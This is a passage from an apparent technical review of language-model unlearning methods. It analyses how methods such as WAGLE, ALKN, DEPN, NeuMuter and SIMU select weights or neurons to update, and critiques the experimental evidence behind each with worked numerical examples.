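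They also varied γ directly. Forgetting improved on TOFU as γ fell, but on the Harry Potter task it was better with a large γ. These comparisons plot only forgetting, so they don't show whether a small γ helps preserve retained knowledge. A γ of 10⁻⁶ also implies that retraining would move the weight in the table by 10, a thousand times its own size, which is an implausible estimate.

### The sign that WAGLE discards

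A small step that lowers the forget loss also lowers the retain loss when r_i and g_i have the same sign, and raises it when their signs differ. Ranking by absolute value discards the signs. Disruption masking, a method aimed mainly at making forgetting last, allows an update only where the two gradients have the same sign.

The five-weight example from earlier shows how much these choices matter. The table adds retain gradients and the absolute WAGLE score for three values of γ. The last column is the squared ratio of forget gradient to retain gradient, the basis of another family of methods. Bold marks the two weights each score selects at 40% density.

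| Weight | Value | Forget gradient | Retain gradient | WAGLE, γ = 10⁻⁶ | WAGLE, γ = 1 | WAGLE, γ = 10⁴ | Squared ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.010 | 0.010 | **400** |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.38 | **152,000** | **0.148** | 0.004 | 1.1 |
| 3 | −0.80 | 0.10 | −0.01 | 1,000 | **0.079** | **0.080** | 100 |
| 4 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.02 | **6,000** | 0.054 | **0.060** | **225** |
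| 5 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 3,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

Each of the three values of γ gives a different pair of weights. At γ = 10⁻⁶, WAGLE selects weights 2 and 4. Lowering weight 2 would reduce both losses, but raising weight 4 to help forgetting would increase the retain loss.

If the retain gradient of weight 2 were −0.38 instead of 0.38, lowering the weight would still help forgetting, but it would damage retained knowledge more than changing any of the other four weights. Yet the WAGLE score of weight 2 at γ = 1 would rise slightly, from 0.148 to 0.156.

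The squared ratio excludes weight 2 whatever the sign of its retain gradient, because that gradient is large either way. In one plain gradient step on the forget loss with learning rate η, updating the ratio's pair, weights 1 and 4, gives only 35% of the reduction from updating all five weights, and the retain loss rises by about 0.006η. Updating WAGLE's pair at γ = 1 gives 65%, and the retain loss falls by 0.151η. If the sign of weight 2's retain gradient were reversed, updating WAGLE's pair would raise the retain loss by 0.153η, about 25 times as much as updating the ratio's pair. Using a ratio means missing some possible gains to avoid large increases in the retain loss, which seems sensible if one expects the gradients' signs to change during training.

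### Selecting by a ratio

The squared ratio comes from Selective Synaptic Dampening, which Foster and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2023. They compute the diagonal Fisher score of each weight twice, once on the forget set and once on the full training data. The method selects weight i if

F_i(forget) > α · F_i(full)

where α is a threshold. The density isn't fixed in advance, since any number of weights may pass. In the example, with the retain set standing in for the full data and α = 10, weights 1, 3 and 4 pass.

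The method then rescales the selected weights without any training. It multiplies each one by the smaller of 1 and c · F_i(full)/F_i(forget), where c is a constant. With c = 1, weight 4 shrinks by a factor of 225, from 0.20 to about 0.0009. But its forget gradient is negative, so to first order shrinking it raises the forget loss, which is the wrong direction. Fisher scores can't be used to detect this because they have no sign.

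Squaring gradients before averaging them has an advantage on the retain side. If two retained examples have opposite gradients for a weight, the average is zero and the weight appears safe to change, even though moving it far in either direction would probably hurt performance on one of the examples. The Fisher score reflects this dependence because squared gradients don't cancel.

Anjarlekar and Pombra (2026), in *LLM Unlearning using Gradient Ratio-Based Influence Estimation and Noise Injection*, bring the ratio to language models, but average the gradients before taking absolute values:

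score_i = |g_i| / (|r_i| + c)

The constant c is the 5th percentile of the absolute retain gradients. It prevents a weight from getting a very high score just because its retain gradient is almost zero. In the example, this percentile is 0.0028, using linear interpolation. Weight 1, which had the highest plain ratio, then falls to third place, and the mask selects weights 3 and 4. This seems to be an improvement, because weight 1 has a forget gradient of only 0.02 and can contribute little to forgetting.

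Their experiments compare this score with WAGLE and with the forget gradient alone. They removed 10% of the TOFU authors from a Llama 2 model using preference optimization, choosing each mask's density from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The table gives keyword accuracy, which measures whether key facts from the correct answer appear in the model's answer. This accuracy should be low for the forgotten authors and high elsewhere.

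| Score used for the mask | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gradient | 0.034 | 0.885 | 0.880 | 0.879 |
| WAGLE | 0.036 | 0.913 | 0.901 | 0.873 |
| Gradient ratio | 0.016 | 0.933 | 0.891 | 0.856 |

The ratio does best on the forgotten and the retained authors, but on world facts both scores that use retain data do worse than the forget gradient alone. A plausible explanation is that the retain gradient protects only the kind of knowledge in the retain set, here knowledge of other fictional authors. The results are averages of three runs, and gaps of one or two points may be noise.

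Anjarlekar and Pombra also add Gaussian noise to the selected weights before training. They argue that a model already trained on both sets has small gradients, which slow unlearning, and that noise disturbs the memorised text and makes the gradients larger. They try variances of 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, which correspond to standard deviations from 0.01 to 0.1. Weights in models of this size are typically a few hundredths or less, so even the smallest amount of noise disturbs them substantially.

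The evidence that the noise helps is mixed. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, where chance is 25%, it lowered accuracy from 28% to 26% with NPO and from 26.1% to 25.2% with gradient difference. On TOFU, it lowered keyword accuracy for the forgotten authors only from 0.016 to 0.015 with preference optimization. With NPO, it raised that accuracy from 0.07 to 0.12, though it also preserved more knowledge of the retained authors. With WAGLE's mask, noise made unlearning of the cybersecurity material slightly less effective.

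Using retain data to compute a mask adds little time compared with the unlearning itself. Jia and colleagues report four minutes for WAGLE, 0.59 minutes for Wanda's scores and 0.01 minutes for a random mask, while unlearning takes about thirty minutes. Anjarlekar and Pombra measured 132 for their own mask and 124 for WAGLE's, against about 2,000 for ten epochs of unlearning. They give no unit, but seconds would fit the three minutes per epoch they report elsewhere.

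### Comparing directions in groups of weights

For a single weight, the forget and retain gradients can only have the same sign or opposite signs. For a group of weights, each gradient is a vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

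In *To Forget or Not?*, Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) developed MemFlex after finding that existing unlearning methods often erased knowledge that a model should keep. Their benchmark covers copyrighted content and private information, and tests whether unlearning also removes related knowledge that should stay. MemFlex selects a module if its forget gradient is larger than one threshold and the cosine between its forget and retain gradients is below another. The first condition identifies modules that can affect the target knowledge, and the second excludes those where the two gradients point in similar directions.

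By this reasoning, agreement between the gradients is a danger, whereas disruption masking requires it. Both can be right, because what agreement means depends on which loss produced the forget gradient. If both gradients come from ordinary training losses, agreement means that unlearning, which moves against the forget set's training signal, will also damage the retained knowledge. If the forget gradient comes from a loss such as gradient ascent, its sign is reversed, and agreement means that a single step can serve both aims. Combining one method's rule with another's gradients could therefore select exactly the wrong modules.

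Suppose weights 1 and 2 from the table form one module, and weights 3 and 4 form another. The table lists gradients of the forget loss, which give cosines of about 1.00 for the first module and −0.99 for the second. If the forget loss is gradient ascent, using ordinary training gradients on the forget set would flip the signs, to −1.00 and 0.99. MemFlex's rule would then select the first module, where lowering weight 2 reduces both losses.

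In an earlier method, Charles Yu and colleagues used cosines to compare gradients (*Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, 2023). They targeted social bias and had no separate retain set, but used pairs of sentences that differ only in a term such as "he" or "she". They split each weight matrix into rows or columns and computed the gradient for each sentence of a pair. Where the two gradients are similar, that row or column probably handles what the sentences share, such as grammar and the rest of the meaning. The method updates only the rows or columns where the gradients are least similar, so the comparison partly replaces a retain set.

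This is an elegant way to protect shared knowledge, but it needs a close counterpart for every forget example. While swapping a pronoun easily produces one, it is much less clear what the counterpart of a page from a novel would be.

### Masks that change over successive requests

In practice, deletion requests tend to arrive one after another. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) identifies two ways damage then builds up. The model loses some utility with each request, and these losses accumulate. Earlier requests also partly erase the data that later ones target, so unlearning at full strength for a later request removes too much.

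Their method, ALKN, begins by training a copy of the model on the forget data, which strengthens the memory. It then subtracts most of the resulting change from the original:

θ_new = θ − 0.8(θ_ft − θ)

where θ_ft is the copy. If this training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, the unlearned model has 0.476. To avoid overshooting, the training gives less weight to tokens that the model has already partly forgotten. A token at a probability of 0.5 counts about one seventy-fifth as much as one at a probability of 1.

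The mask comes from a running score m for every weight, which starts at zero for each request. After each training step, the method updates the scores by

m ← m + λ(G_u ⊙ G_r) − μM

Here λ is 0.8, G_u is the gradient that strengthens the memory, and G_r is the retain gradient at the start of the request. M is 1 for each weight that an earlier request's final mask selected, and μ is the deviation of the values in G_u. At first every weight can change. A rising threshold then freezes the weights with the lowest scores until the density reaches 30%. Weights in M also get a lower learning rate.

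This schedule makes the mask less likely to become outdated, since a weight can still gain a high score before the threshold reaches it. It also lets most frozen weights move a little before they freeze. Storing G_r throughout training takes about 14 gigabytes of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per value. Wuerkaixi and colleagues suggest keeping only the signs of its largest entries to reduce this.

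They intend m to rise where changing a weight would help both unlearning and retention, but the sign in their formula has the opposite effect. Suppose a weight has gradients G_u = 0.2 and G_r = 0.1, and the learning rate is 0.01. Strengthening the memory lowers the weight by 0.002. Subtracting 0.8 of that change leaves the weight 0.0016 higher than before, which raises the retain loss because the retain gradient G_r is positive. But the formula adds 0.016 to m, making the weight more likely to stay trainable. Applying the chain rule to their objective gives a minus sign in front of the gradient product.

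After the first request, this probably makes little difference, because the term that penalises earlier choices is likely to be much larger. For a typical entry of G_u, the gradient product exceeds μ only if the retain gradient is above about 1, whereas typical gradient entries in a large model are tens of thousands of times smaller. If so, the mask mainly directs each request to weights that earlier requests had not selected. At 30% per request, the first three requests would select 90% of the weights, and the fourth would include the remaining 10%. From the fifth request on, M would mark every weight and no longer affect the choice.

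The experiments cover TOFU, BBC news articles and three Harry Potter books. For TOFU, Wuerkaixi and colleagues made five unlearning requests, each covering four authors. The table shows the results for Phi-1.5, a small language model, after the fifth request. Overlap measures how much of the correct answers about that request's authors the model still reproduces. Wuerkaixi and colleagues consider an overlap of about 0.35 low enough. Utility is TOFU's own utility measure with an added test of general text.

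| Method | Overlap with forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.985 | 0.524 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 0.323 | 0.184 |
| Training and subtracting only | 0.303 | 0.296 |
| WAGLE | 0.373 | 0.301 |
| ALKN without its changing mask | 0.307 | 0.389 |
| ALKN | 0.331 | 0.453 |

ALKN beat WAGLE on both measures, though its utility still fell by 0.07, or 13%, from the original. The paper's text gives a fall of less than 0.06, which matches the fall since the first request. On the Harry Potter books, with Llama 2, ALKN again forgot more than WAGLE and kept more general knowledge. Its score on general text still fell from 0.764 to 0.562, but the score for NPO with a retain loss fell to zero.

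The row without the changing mask comes closest to testing the selection itself. Removing the mask lowered utility by 0.064 after five requests, but the model also forgot slightly more, so the two versions weren't compared at equal forgetting. After the first request, the full method was better on both measures by only about 0.01.

Part of this gain might come from changing fewer weights as training goes on. Wuerkaixi and colleagues don't test a random mask that shrinks from 100% to 30% on the same schedule. Because that control is missing and a sign appears to favor the wrong weights, the experiment supports limiting the updates more than it supports ALKN's way of choosing them.

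## How are whole neurons selected?

Gradient scores for single weights don't account for how a model groups its weights. Other methods select whole neurons in the feed-forward layers, because many researchers think a language model stores facts there.

### Why a neuron might hold a fact

A feed-forward layer takes in one vector for each token and returns another. Leaving out bias terms, its output is

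a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_n v_n

The number a_i is the activation of neuron i. The layer computes it from the incoming vector using the neuron's input weights and a nonlinear function, so it depends on the text. The vector v_i is the neuron's value vector, which is the same for every text.

Suppose a layer has three neurons with value vectors (3, 1), (0, 2) and (−1, 1), and a token gives them activations of 2, 0 and 0.5. The output is (6, 2) + (0, 0) + (−0.5, 0.5) = (5.5, 2.5). Switching off the first neuron leaves (−0.5, 0.5).

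*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this sum has almost the same form as a key-value memory, which compares an input with stored keys and returns a blend of the matching values. It conjectured that a neuron's input weights detect a pattern in the text and that its value vector represents the tokens likely to come next. For example, a neuron might become active after "The capital of France is" and have a value vector that makes "Paris" more likely. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents this as one interpretation of the layer.

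If the conjecture is right, neurons are convenient units for unlearning. Deleting one removes a single term from the sum, which changes the layer's output only for texts that activate the neuron. But a layer with random weights, which stores nothing, computes a sum of the same form, so the formula alone isn't evidence that each fact has its own neuron. A fact might depend on small terms from hundreds of neurons, each of which also contributes to hundreds of other facts.

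### Scoring by activation

The simplest score measures how much a neuron adds to the layer's output on the forget set. Lee and colleagues, who took it from earlier work, define it as

A_i = mean over answer tokens of |a_i| · ‖v_i‖

where ‖v_i‖ is the length of the value vector. They then normalise the scores within each layer so that they can compare neurons across layers. In the three-neuron example, the scores before normalising are 6.3, 0 and 0.7.

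The activation score is closely related to the gradient scores for single weights. For one token, let δ be the gradient of the forget loss with respect to the layer's output. The chain rule gives

gradient for v_i = a_i δ

gradient for a_i = v_i · δ

Every neuron in the layer has the same δ, so for that token, ranking value vectors by gradient size is the same as ranking them by |a_i|. Multiplying each gradient size by the length of its value vector gives a neuron version of weight times gradient and, as with single weights, removes the dependence on scale.

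However, the activation score ignores direction. If δ is (0.1, −0.3), the first neuron's contribution of (6, 2) has a dot product of zero with δ, so a small change in its activation would have no first-order effect on the loss. The third neuron's contribution is much shorter, but its dot product with δ is −0.2. The neuron with the highest activation score therefore barely affects how well the model recalls this token. The score is also high for neurons that are active on almost any text, because it uses only the forget set. In Lee and colleagues' tests, unlearning with this score did no better than with random neurons.

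### Comparing activations on two sets

Selective pruning deals with the problem of generally active neurons by comparing each neuron's activations on the forget and retain sets. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, define the score as

importance on the forget set / (importance on the retain set + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They tried four measures of importance: how often the activation is positive, its mean absolute value, its root mean square and its standard deviation. These can disagree. A neuron with a constant activation of 5 has a root mean square of 5 but a standard deviation of zero, although deleting it would change the layer's output on every token. The mean absolute value performed most reliably, so they used it for their main results.

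The method deletes the highest-scoring neurons by setting their input and output weights to zero, without further training. It removes 2% of the feed-forward neurons at a time and recomputes the scores after each step, because other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a deleted part.

Pochinkov and Schoots mostly tried to remove a model's ability to predict computer code while keeping its ability to predict general text. In OPT-6.7B, a language model from Meta, they could reduce accuracy on code by about 35% while reducing accuracy on general text by 5%. When they reduced accuracy on code by 80%, accuracy on general text fell by 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text. This matters because most unlearning requests concern a few facts or documents, which probably resemble the retained text more than code resembles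 general text.

They also pruned neurons in the attention layers. For each kind of pruning, the table shows the largest gap between the drop in accuracy on code and the drop on general text.

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Attention neurons |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Galactica-1.3B | 52.4 | 41.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 46.2 | 46.6 |
| RoBERTa-355M | 58.3 | 41.5 |

Feed-forward neurons are more specialised in three of the four models. Pythia is the only one trained without dropout, and Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout makes neurons more specialised, though the models also differ in other ways. When Pochinkov and Schoots reversed the task and tried to make a model forget general text while keeping code, pruning by some of the attention scores worked less well than pruning at random.

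The ratio fails to measure how much the model depends on a neuron overall. A neuron with mean activations of 50 on the forget set and 40 on the retain set scores 1.25, the same as one with means of 0.05 and 0.04. Multiplying the activations by the length of the neuron's value vector wouldn't help, because the length appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, apart from the effect of ε.

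Pochinkov and Schoots pruned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to stop it from producing toxic comments. Deleting 0.5% of its feed-forward neurons and 0.5% of its attention neurons lowered the share of toxic outputs from 1.5% to zero, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. But after a second step of the same size, MMLU accuracy was 0% and perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was above 100,000. Pruning only attention neurons didn't cause this collapse. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second step deleted a few feed-forward neurons with very large activations that the whole model needs.

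### Measuring the effect of switching a neuron off

Integrated gradients estimate how much a neuron contributes to a particular answer. The method scales the neuron's activation from zero up to its actual value in m equal steps, and computes the gradient of the answer's probability P at each step. With an actual activation of β, the score is

(β/m) · (sum of the m gradients)

The worked example below uses an activation of 1.5 and three steps. The probability follows an S-shaped curve, P = 1/(1 + e^(3−4a)), where a is the activation.

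| Step | Activation | Probability of the answer | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.18 |

The gradients add up to 1.76, and β/m is 0.5, so the score is 0.88. With the neuron off, the probability is 0.05, so switching it off lowers the probability by 0.90. The score gets closer to this change as the number of steps grows, because adding up a function's slopes along a path gives its total change. Multiplying the neuron's actual activation by the gradient at that point gives only 0.27, because the curve is nearly flat there. Integrated gradients are therefore especially useful for text that the model has memorised so well that its probability barely responds to small changes.

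Scaling each neuron separately takes a lot of computation. BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, so twenty steps per neuron would take about 740,000 gradient computations for each piece of text. Scaling a whole layer's activations together gives the gradients for all its neurons at once, which reduces the total to 240. Each score is then a neuron's share of the effect of switching off the whole layer, not an estimate of the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

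In *DEPN*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) used integrated gradients to score neurons, in one of the early attempts to make a language model forget by editing neurons. They trained BERT-base on emails from the energy company Enron and tried to remove phone numbers it had memorised. For an answer of several tokens, their formula divides the gradient of each token's probability by that probability and adds up the results, which gives the gradient of the whole answer's log probability. The method then finds the neurons that are among the highest-scoring for the most texts and sets their activations to zero.

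They measured memorisation by exposure, which is log₂ of the number of possible phone numbers minus log₂ of the rank the model gives to the true one. With a million possibilities, the top-ranked number has an exposure of about 20, and the number ranked 1,000th about 10. Switching off 200 neurons, 0.5% of the total, reduced the average exposure of twenty phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78, which makes the true number's rank about 60 times worse. Perplexity on other emails rose only from 3.07 to 3.11. A BERT model that had never seen the emails had an exposure of 1.58, so the edit left much of the memorisation in place.

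Wu and colleagues also switched off 200 random neurons, which lowered exposure from 15.54 to 12.48 without changing perplexity. (Elsewhere they give the starting value as 15.74.) That drop is more than half of the reduction they got by switching off selected neurons. Selection helped, but a memorised phone number seems fragile enough that switching off neurons almost anywhere disturbs it.

The forgetting also depended on the prompt. In a test where every number had followed "Contact me at" in training, exposure fell from 12.52 to 9.77 with that prompt, but only from 13.04 to 12.84 with "You can call me at". Wu and colleagues count this as evidence of robustness because exposure fell with every prompt they tried. But a fall of 0.2 makes the true number's rank only about 15% worse, which would hardly hinder an attacker. The neurons they found may do more to link the training phrase to the number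 than to store the number.

The method also worked poorly on large forget sets. With 1,000 phone numbers to forget, switching off 2,000 neurons reduced exposure only from 8.32 to 8.03, while perplexity rose to 3.81.

### Training the mask directly

Instead of scoring neurons by a formula, one can let training find the ones to turn down. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, do this with a method called NeuMuter. It gives every feed-forward neuron a multiplier between 0 and 1, so the layer's output becomes

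m₁a₁v₁ + m₂a₂v₂ + … + m_n a_n v_n

Training changes only the multipliers and leaves the model's own weights frozen. The training objective has three parts. The first raises the loss on the forget set. The second keeps the model's predictions close to the original ones on altered copies of the forget texts, in which BERT has replaced the words. These copies have similar grammar but lack the specific content, so preserving predictions on them makes the mask less likely to mute neurons that handle language in general. It also removes the need for a retain set. The third part penalises the share of neurons that the mask mutes.

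After training, NeuMuter selects the neurons with the lowest multipliers and resets the other neurons' multipliers to 1. The selected neurons keep their trained multipliers, so a neuron with a multiplier of 0.3 still contributes 30% of its usual amount.

Hou and colleagues tested this on GPT-Neo models with up to 2.7 billion parameters. They ran each method until the model recalled 32 memorised training passages no better than unseen text, which makes the damage from different methods easier to compare. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity on general text was 17.9 with NeuMuter and 246 when they instead zeroed neurons found by integrated gradients. NeuMuter's advantage over the best method that trained all the weights was much smaller, with perplexities of 16.5 and 16.9 for the largest model.

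They conclude that memorisation is located in about 1% of feed-forward neurons. Their experiment shows that turning down about 1% of the neurons is enough to suppress recall of 32 passages. This is useful, but it doesn't show that those neurons store the passages, or that a different 1% wouldn't have worked just as well. They didn't test random neurons, or train a second mask that couldn't use the first one's neurons.

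The figure of 1% also depends on the method. NeuMuter chooses the cutoff by sorting the multipliers from smallest to largest and adding them up until they reach 5% of the total. It then selects the neurons whose multipliers are below the value at that point. The smallest 5% of the multipliers cannot add up to more than 5% of the total, so this point is always at least 5% of the way through the list. The rule can therefore select as few as 1% of neurons only if many multipliers are tied at the cutoff, most likely because training left nearly all of them at exactly 1. In that case, the 1% is the share of neurons that training turned down at all, which depends on how heavily the objective penalises muting.

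Hou and colleagues' test of different layers also weakens the claim. Training selected more neurons in the early layers, but muting the selected neurons in the first ten layers of the 1.3-billion-parameter model reduced recall by only 2.26%, compared with 55.03% for those in later layers. Many of the selected neurons therefore had little to do with recalling the passages.

A rough count suggests that the neurons can't be dedicated to particular passages either. Hou and colleagues drew their 32 passages from a collection of 15,000 that the GPT-Neo models had memorised, enough for about 469 groups of that size. If each group needs 1% of the neurons, the average neuron belongs to the masks of more than four groups, so muting it for one group would affect others. To find out where a passage is actually stored, researchers would need a model in which the location is already known, as in experiments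 that plant text in chosen neurons.

### Switching neurons off or retraining them

DEPN and selective pruning switch neurons off, and NeuMuter turns them down, so all three can only shrink a neuron's contribution. Other methods use neuron scores to decide which weights to fine-tune, and fine-tuning can change every entry in a neuron's value vector.

In the three-neuron example, suppose the first component of the output supports a fact to forget and the second supports something to keep. Switching off the first neuron removes its contribution of (6, 2) from the output, which damages both. Retraining can instead change the neuron's value vector from (3, 1) to (0, 1), which removes the unwanted 6 and keeps the 2. The output is then (−0.5, 2.5).

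But retraining the third neuron can produce exactly the same output, because changing its value vector from (−1, 1) to (−13, 1) cancels the first neuron's unwanted contribution. The third neuron played no part in storing the fact and only needed to be active when the fact came up. However, the change also affects every other text that activates this neuron. A score that estimates the effect of switching a neuron off may therefore be a poor guide to which neurons to retrain.

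*SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) combines integrated gradients with retraining. In each layer, it selects the neurons whose score exceeds a fraction t of the layer's highest score. It then trains the model with gradient difference and Sophia, an optimizer that adjusts each weight's step using an estimate of the loss's curvature. After every step, it restores the old values of the frozen feed-forward weights so that weight decay can't change them.

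Agarwal and colleagues' score has a sign problem, at least as printed. Wu and colleagues use the gradient of the answer's probability, while Agarwal and colleagues use the gradient of its loss, which falls when the probability rises. A neuron that helps the model recall the answer therefore gets a negative score under Agarwal and colleagues' method. Selecting the highest scores would pick the neurons that make recall worse, unless the code takes absolute values or reverses the sign.

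The table compares SIMU with training all the weights using the same objective and optimizer. It shows the share of TOFU questions that each model answered exactly right.

| Model | Method | Forget set | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | All weights | 10.25% | 72.25% |
| Llama 2 7B | SIMU | 20.00% | 78.00% |
| OLMo-1B | All weights | 22.75% | 78.00% |
| OLMo-1B | SIMU | 10.25% | 75.50% |

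SIMU kept more but forgot less with Llama 2, and the reverse with OLMo-1B, so neither comparison shows a better trade-off. It did somewhat better on LUME, a benchmark with invented stories, fake personal details and real documents, where an average of its forgetting and retention scores rose from 0.607 to 0.659 for Llama 2 and from 0.728 to 0.740 for OLMo-1B.

It is also unclear whether choosing neurons caused these gains. SIMU also trains all the attention matrices, and Agarwal and colleagues tested neither a random mask nor training the attention matrices alone. Raising the threshold t selects fewer neurons, and on LUME with OLMo-1B, they found that retention mostly improved as they raised t from 0.1 to 1.0. At 1.0, their rule selects no neurons, because no score can exceed the highest one. This suggests that freezing the feed-forward layers completely might work just as well.

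### Converting neurons to weights

When Lee and colleagues make 10% of the value vectors in Llama 3.1 8B trainable, about 188 million weights can change, or 2.3% of the model. The model has 32 layers with 14,336 value vectors each, and every value vector has 4,096 weights, so the 458,752 value vectors contain about 1.88 billion weights in total. Each neuron also has two sets of input weights, each the same size as its value vector, so training all the weights of the same neurons would triple the number of trainable weights.

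SIMU needs a different conversion because its "neurons" aren't hidden units. Agarwal and colleagues report 131,072 neurons for Llama 2 7B, which is 32 layers times 4,096, the length of each layer's output. The model has 11,008 hidden units per layer, or 352,256 in total. A SIMU neuron is therefore one coordinate of a layer's output, and training it changes one entry in every value vector of that layer rather than a whole value vector. On TOFU, SIMU selected 722 of these coordinates (0.6%) for Llama 2. For OLMo-1B it selected 90%, so the mask froze very little of what it covered.

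| What training may change | Number of weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of value vectors, Llama 3.1 8B | 188 million | 2.3% |
| All weights of those neurons | 564 million | 7.0% |
| 80% of single weights, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 billion | 80% |
| SIMU's 722 coordinates, Llama 2 7B | 7.9 million | 0.1% |
| The same coordinates and all attention matrices | 2.2 billion | 32% |

SIMU's feed-forward mask covers only 0.1% of Llama 2, but SIMU can also change the attention matrices, which brings the total to about a third of the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, WAGLE at its lowest recommended density of 80% would let about 34 times as many weights change as Lee and colleagues' method, which updates 10% of value vectors.

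For a method that selects value vectors, a random control is fair only if it also selects whole value vectors. A random mask of 188 million single weights from Llama 3.1 8B would change about 96 of the 4,096 weights in every value vector, while a random mask of 10% of the value vectors would leave the other 90% untouched.

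## Does a mask forget more selectively than a full update or a random mask?

A mask could help because freezing any subset of weights limits the damage, or because the scores identify weights that are safer to change. Comparing a masked update with a full-parameter update measures the two effects together, so testing whether the scores contribute anything also requires a comparison with a random mask of the same density. The TOFU experiments with WAGLE include both comparisons.

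### WAGLE's results on TOFU

Jia and colleagues removed 10% of the TOFU authors from a Llama 2 7B chat model using three objectives. Their forgetting score is the average of four measures: their own version of forget quality, an attacker's test of whether the model trained on the forget set, the share of forget questions the model gets wrong, and how little its answers overlap with the correct ones. Utility is the average of accuracy and overlap on the retained authors, real authors and world facts. The original model scores 0.245 for forgetting and 0.904 for utility. Each cell in the table gives forgetting first and utility second.

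| Objective | Full update | Random mask | LoRA | WAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.516 / 0.812 | 0.495 / 0.809 | 0.317 / 0.866 | 0.535 / 0.813 |
| NPO | 0.958 / 0.562 | 0.955 / 0.423 | 0.940 / 0.680 | 0.960 / 0.619 |
| Preference optimization | 0.723 / 0.889 | 0.719 / 0.877 | 0.722 / 0.867 | 0.742 / 0.894 |

WAGLE beats the full-parameter update and the random mask on both scores with every objective. The gaps are small except in utility with NPO, where WAGLE scores 0.057 above the full-parameter update and 0.196 above the random mask.

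With NPO, utility fell by a surprising 0.139 under the random mask. WAGLE does best at densities of 80% to 95%, so a random mask of the same density would freeze at most a fifth of the weights, scattered evenly through the model. It should behave almost like a full-parameter update, as it does with the other two objectives. Perhaps NPO results vary a lot between runs, or perhaps the learning rate chosen for the random mask was a bad one. Jia and colleagues report averages over several runs (six according to the table's caption, three according to the text) but no measure of spread. If freezing random weights can lower utility by 0.14, a gain of 0.06 from freezing selected ones is hard to interpret.

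The four NPO models in the table had also gone far beyond useful forgetting. Their answers about the forgotten authors matched only 1.5% to 3.1% of the correct wording, while a model never trained on these authors would still get some common words right. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, both the full-parameter model and the WAGLE model answered a question about a forgotten author with a string of unreadable characters. So the biggest gap in the table is between badly damaged models. LoRA, which trains only small add-on matrices, kept more utility than WAGLE but forgot slightly less, and a single pair of scores isn't enough to show which has the better trade-off.

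With gradient difference, WAGLE's gain in forgetting comes entirely from the redefined forget quality. This measure is one minus a p-value, so if the forget and retain sets don't differ, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. Even the average of six independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so the gap between the full-parameter update (0.43) and WAGLE (0.53) could easily be chance. On the other three forgetting measures, WAGLE does worst, averaging 0.537, compared with 0.546 for the full-parameter update and 0.553 for the random mask. With preference optimization, forget quality accounts for more than three quarters of WAGLE's gain in forgetting.

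### Hazardous knowledge, Harry Potter and toxicity

The case for masking is stronger on WMDP, where Jia and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy, which should fall towards 25% for biology and cybersecurity and stay high for MMLU.

| Objective | Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 63.9% | 44.0% | 58.2% |
| Gradient difference | Full update | 33.9% | 34.8% | 44.6% |
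| Gradient difference | WAGLE | 32.2% | 30.4% | 55.3% |
| NPO | Full update | 33.2% | 29.4% | 37.5% |
| NPO | WAGLE | 30.2% | 29.2% | 50.3% |

With gradient difference, the full-parameter update lost 13.6 points on MMLU, while WAGLE lost only 2.9 and forgot more. WAGLE did better on every measure, so the difference isn't just due to stopping at different points on the same trade-off. The scores are ordinary accuracies, so the redefined forget quality doesn't affect this comparison.

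The NPO comparison is less controlled because the mask was not the only thing that changed. Jia and colleagues set λ, the weight of the retain loss, to 4 for the full-parameter update and to 1 for everything else, which means the two runs minimised different objectives. A larger λ should protect retained knowledge, so it doesn't obviously explain why the full-parameter update lost 20.7 points on MMLU.

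The WMDP results don't include a random mask, so we can't tell from them whether WAGLE's choice of weights mattered. They do include masks that select the largest weights, or the weights ranked most important by the pruning method Wanda. WAGLE beat both with gradient difference. With the mask of largest weights, for example, biology accuracy was still 57.3%. But WAGLE may still be no better than a random mask, because these other masks can do much worse than random. On TOFU with NPO, the mask of largest weights had a forgetting score of only 0.267, compared with 0.955 for the random mask.

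For the Harry Potter and detoxification tasks, Jia and colleagues used preference optimization and again included no random mask. WAGLE cut the overlap with the text of the novels to 0.043, against 0.074 for the full-parameter update, and it lowered toxicity scores on two sets of prompts from 0.066 to 0.054 and from 0.092 to 0.067. But it also kept slightly less general ability. Average accuracy on a set of standard tasks was 60.5% against 60.9% after unlearning Harry Potter, and 61.3% against 62.3% after detoxification. WAGLE may simply have moved further along the same trade-off between forgetting and general ability. Any benefit would also come mainly from weight-times-gradient scoring, since γ is very large for these two tasks.

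### How much a density of 80% to 95% leaves to selection

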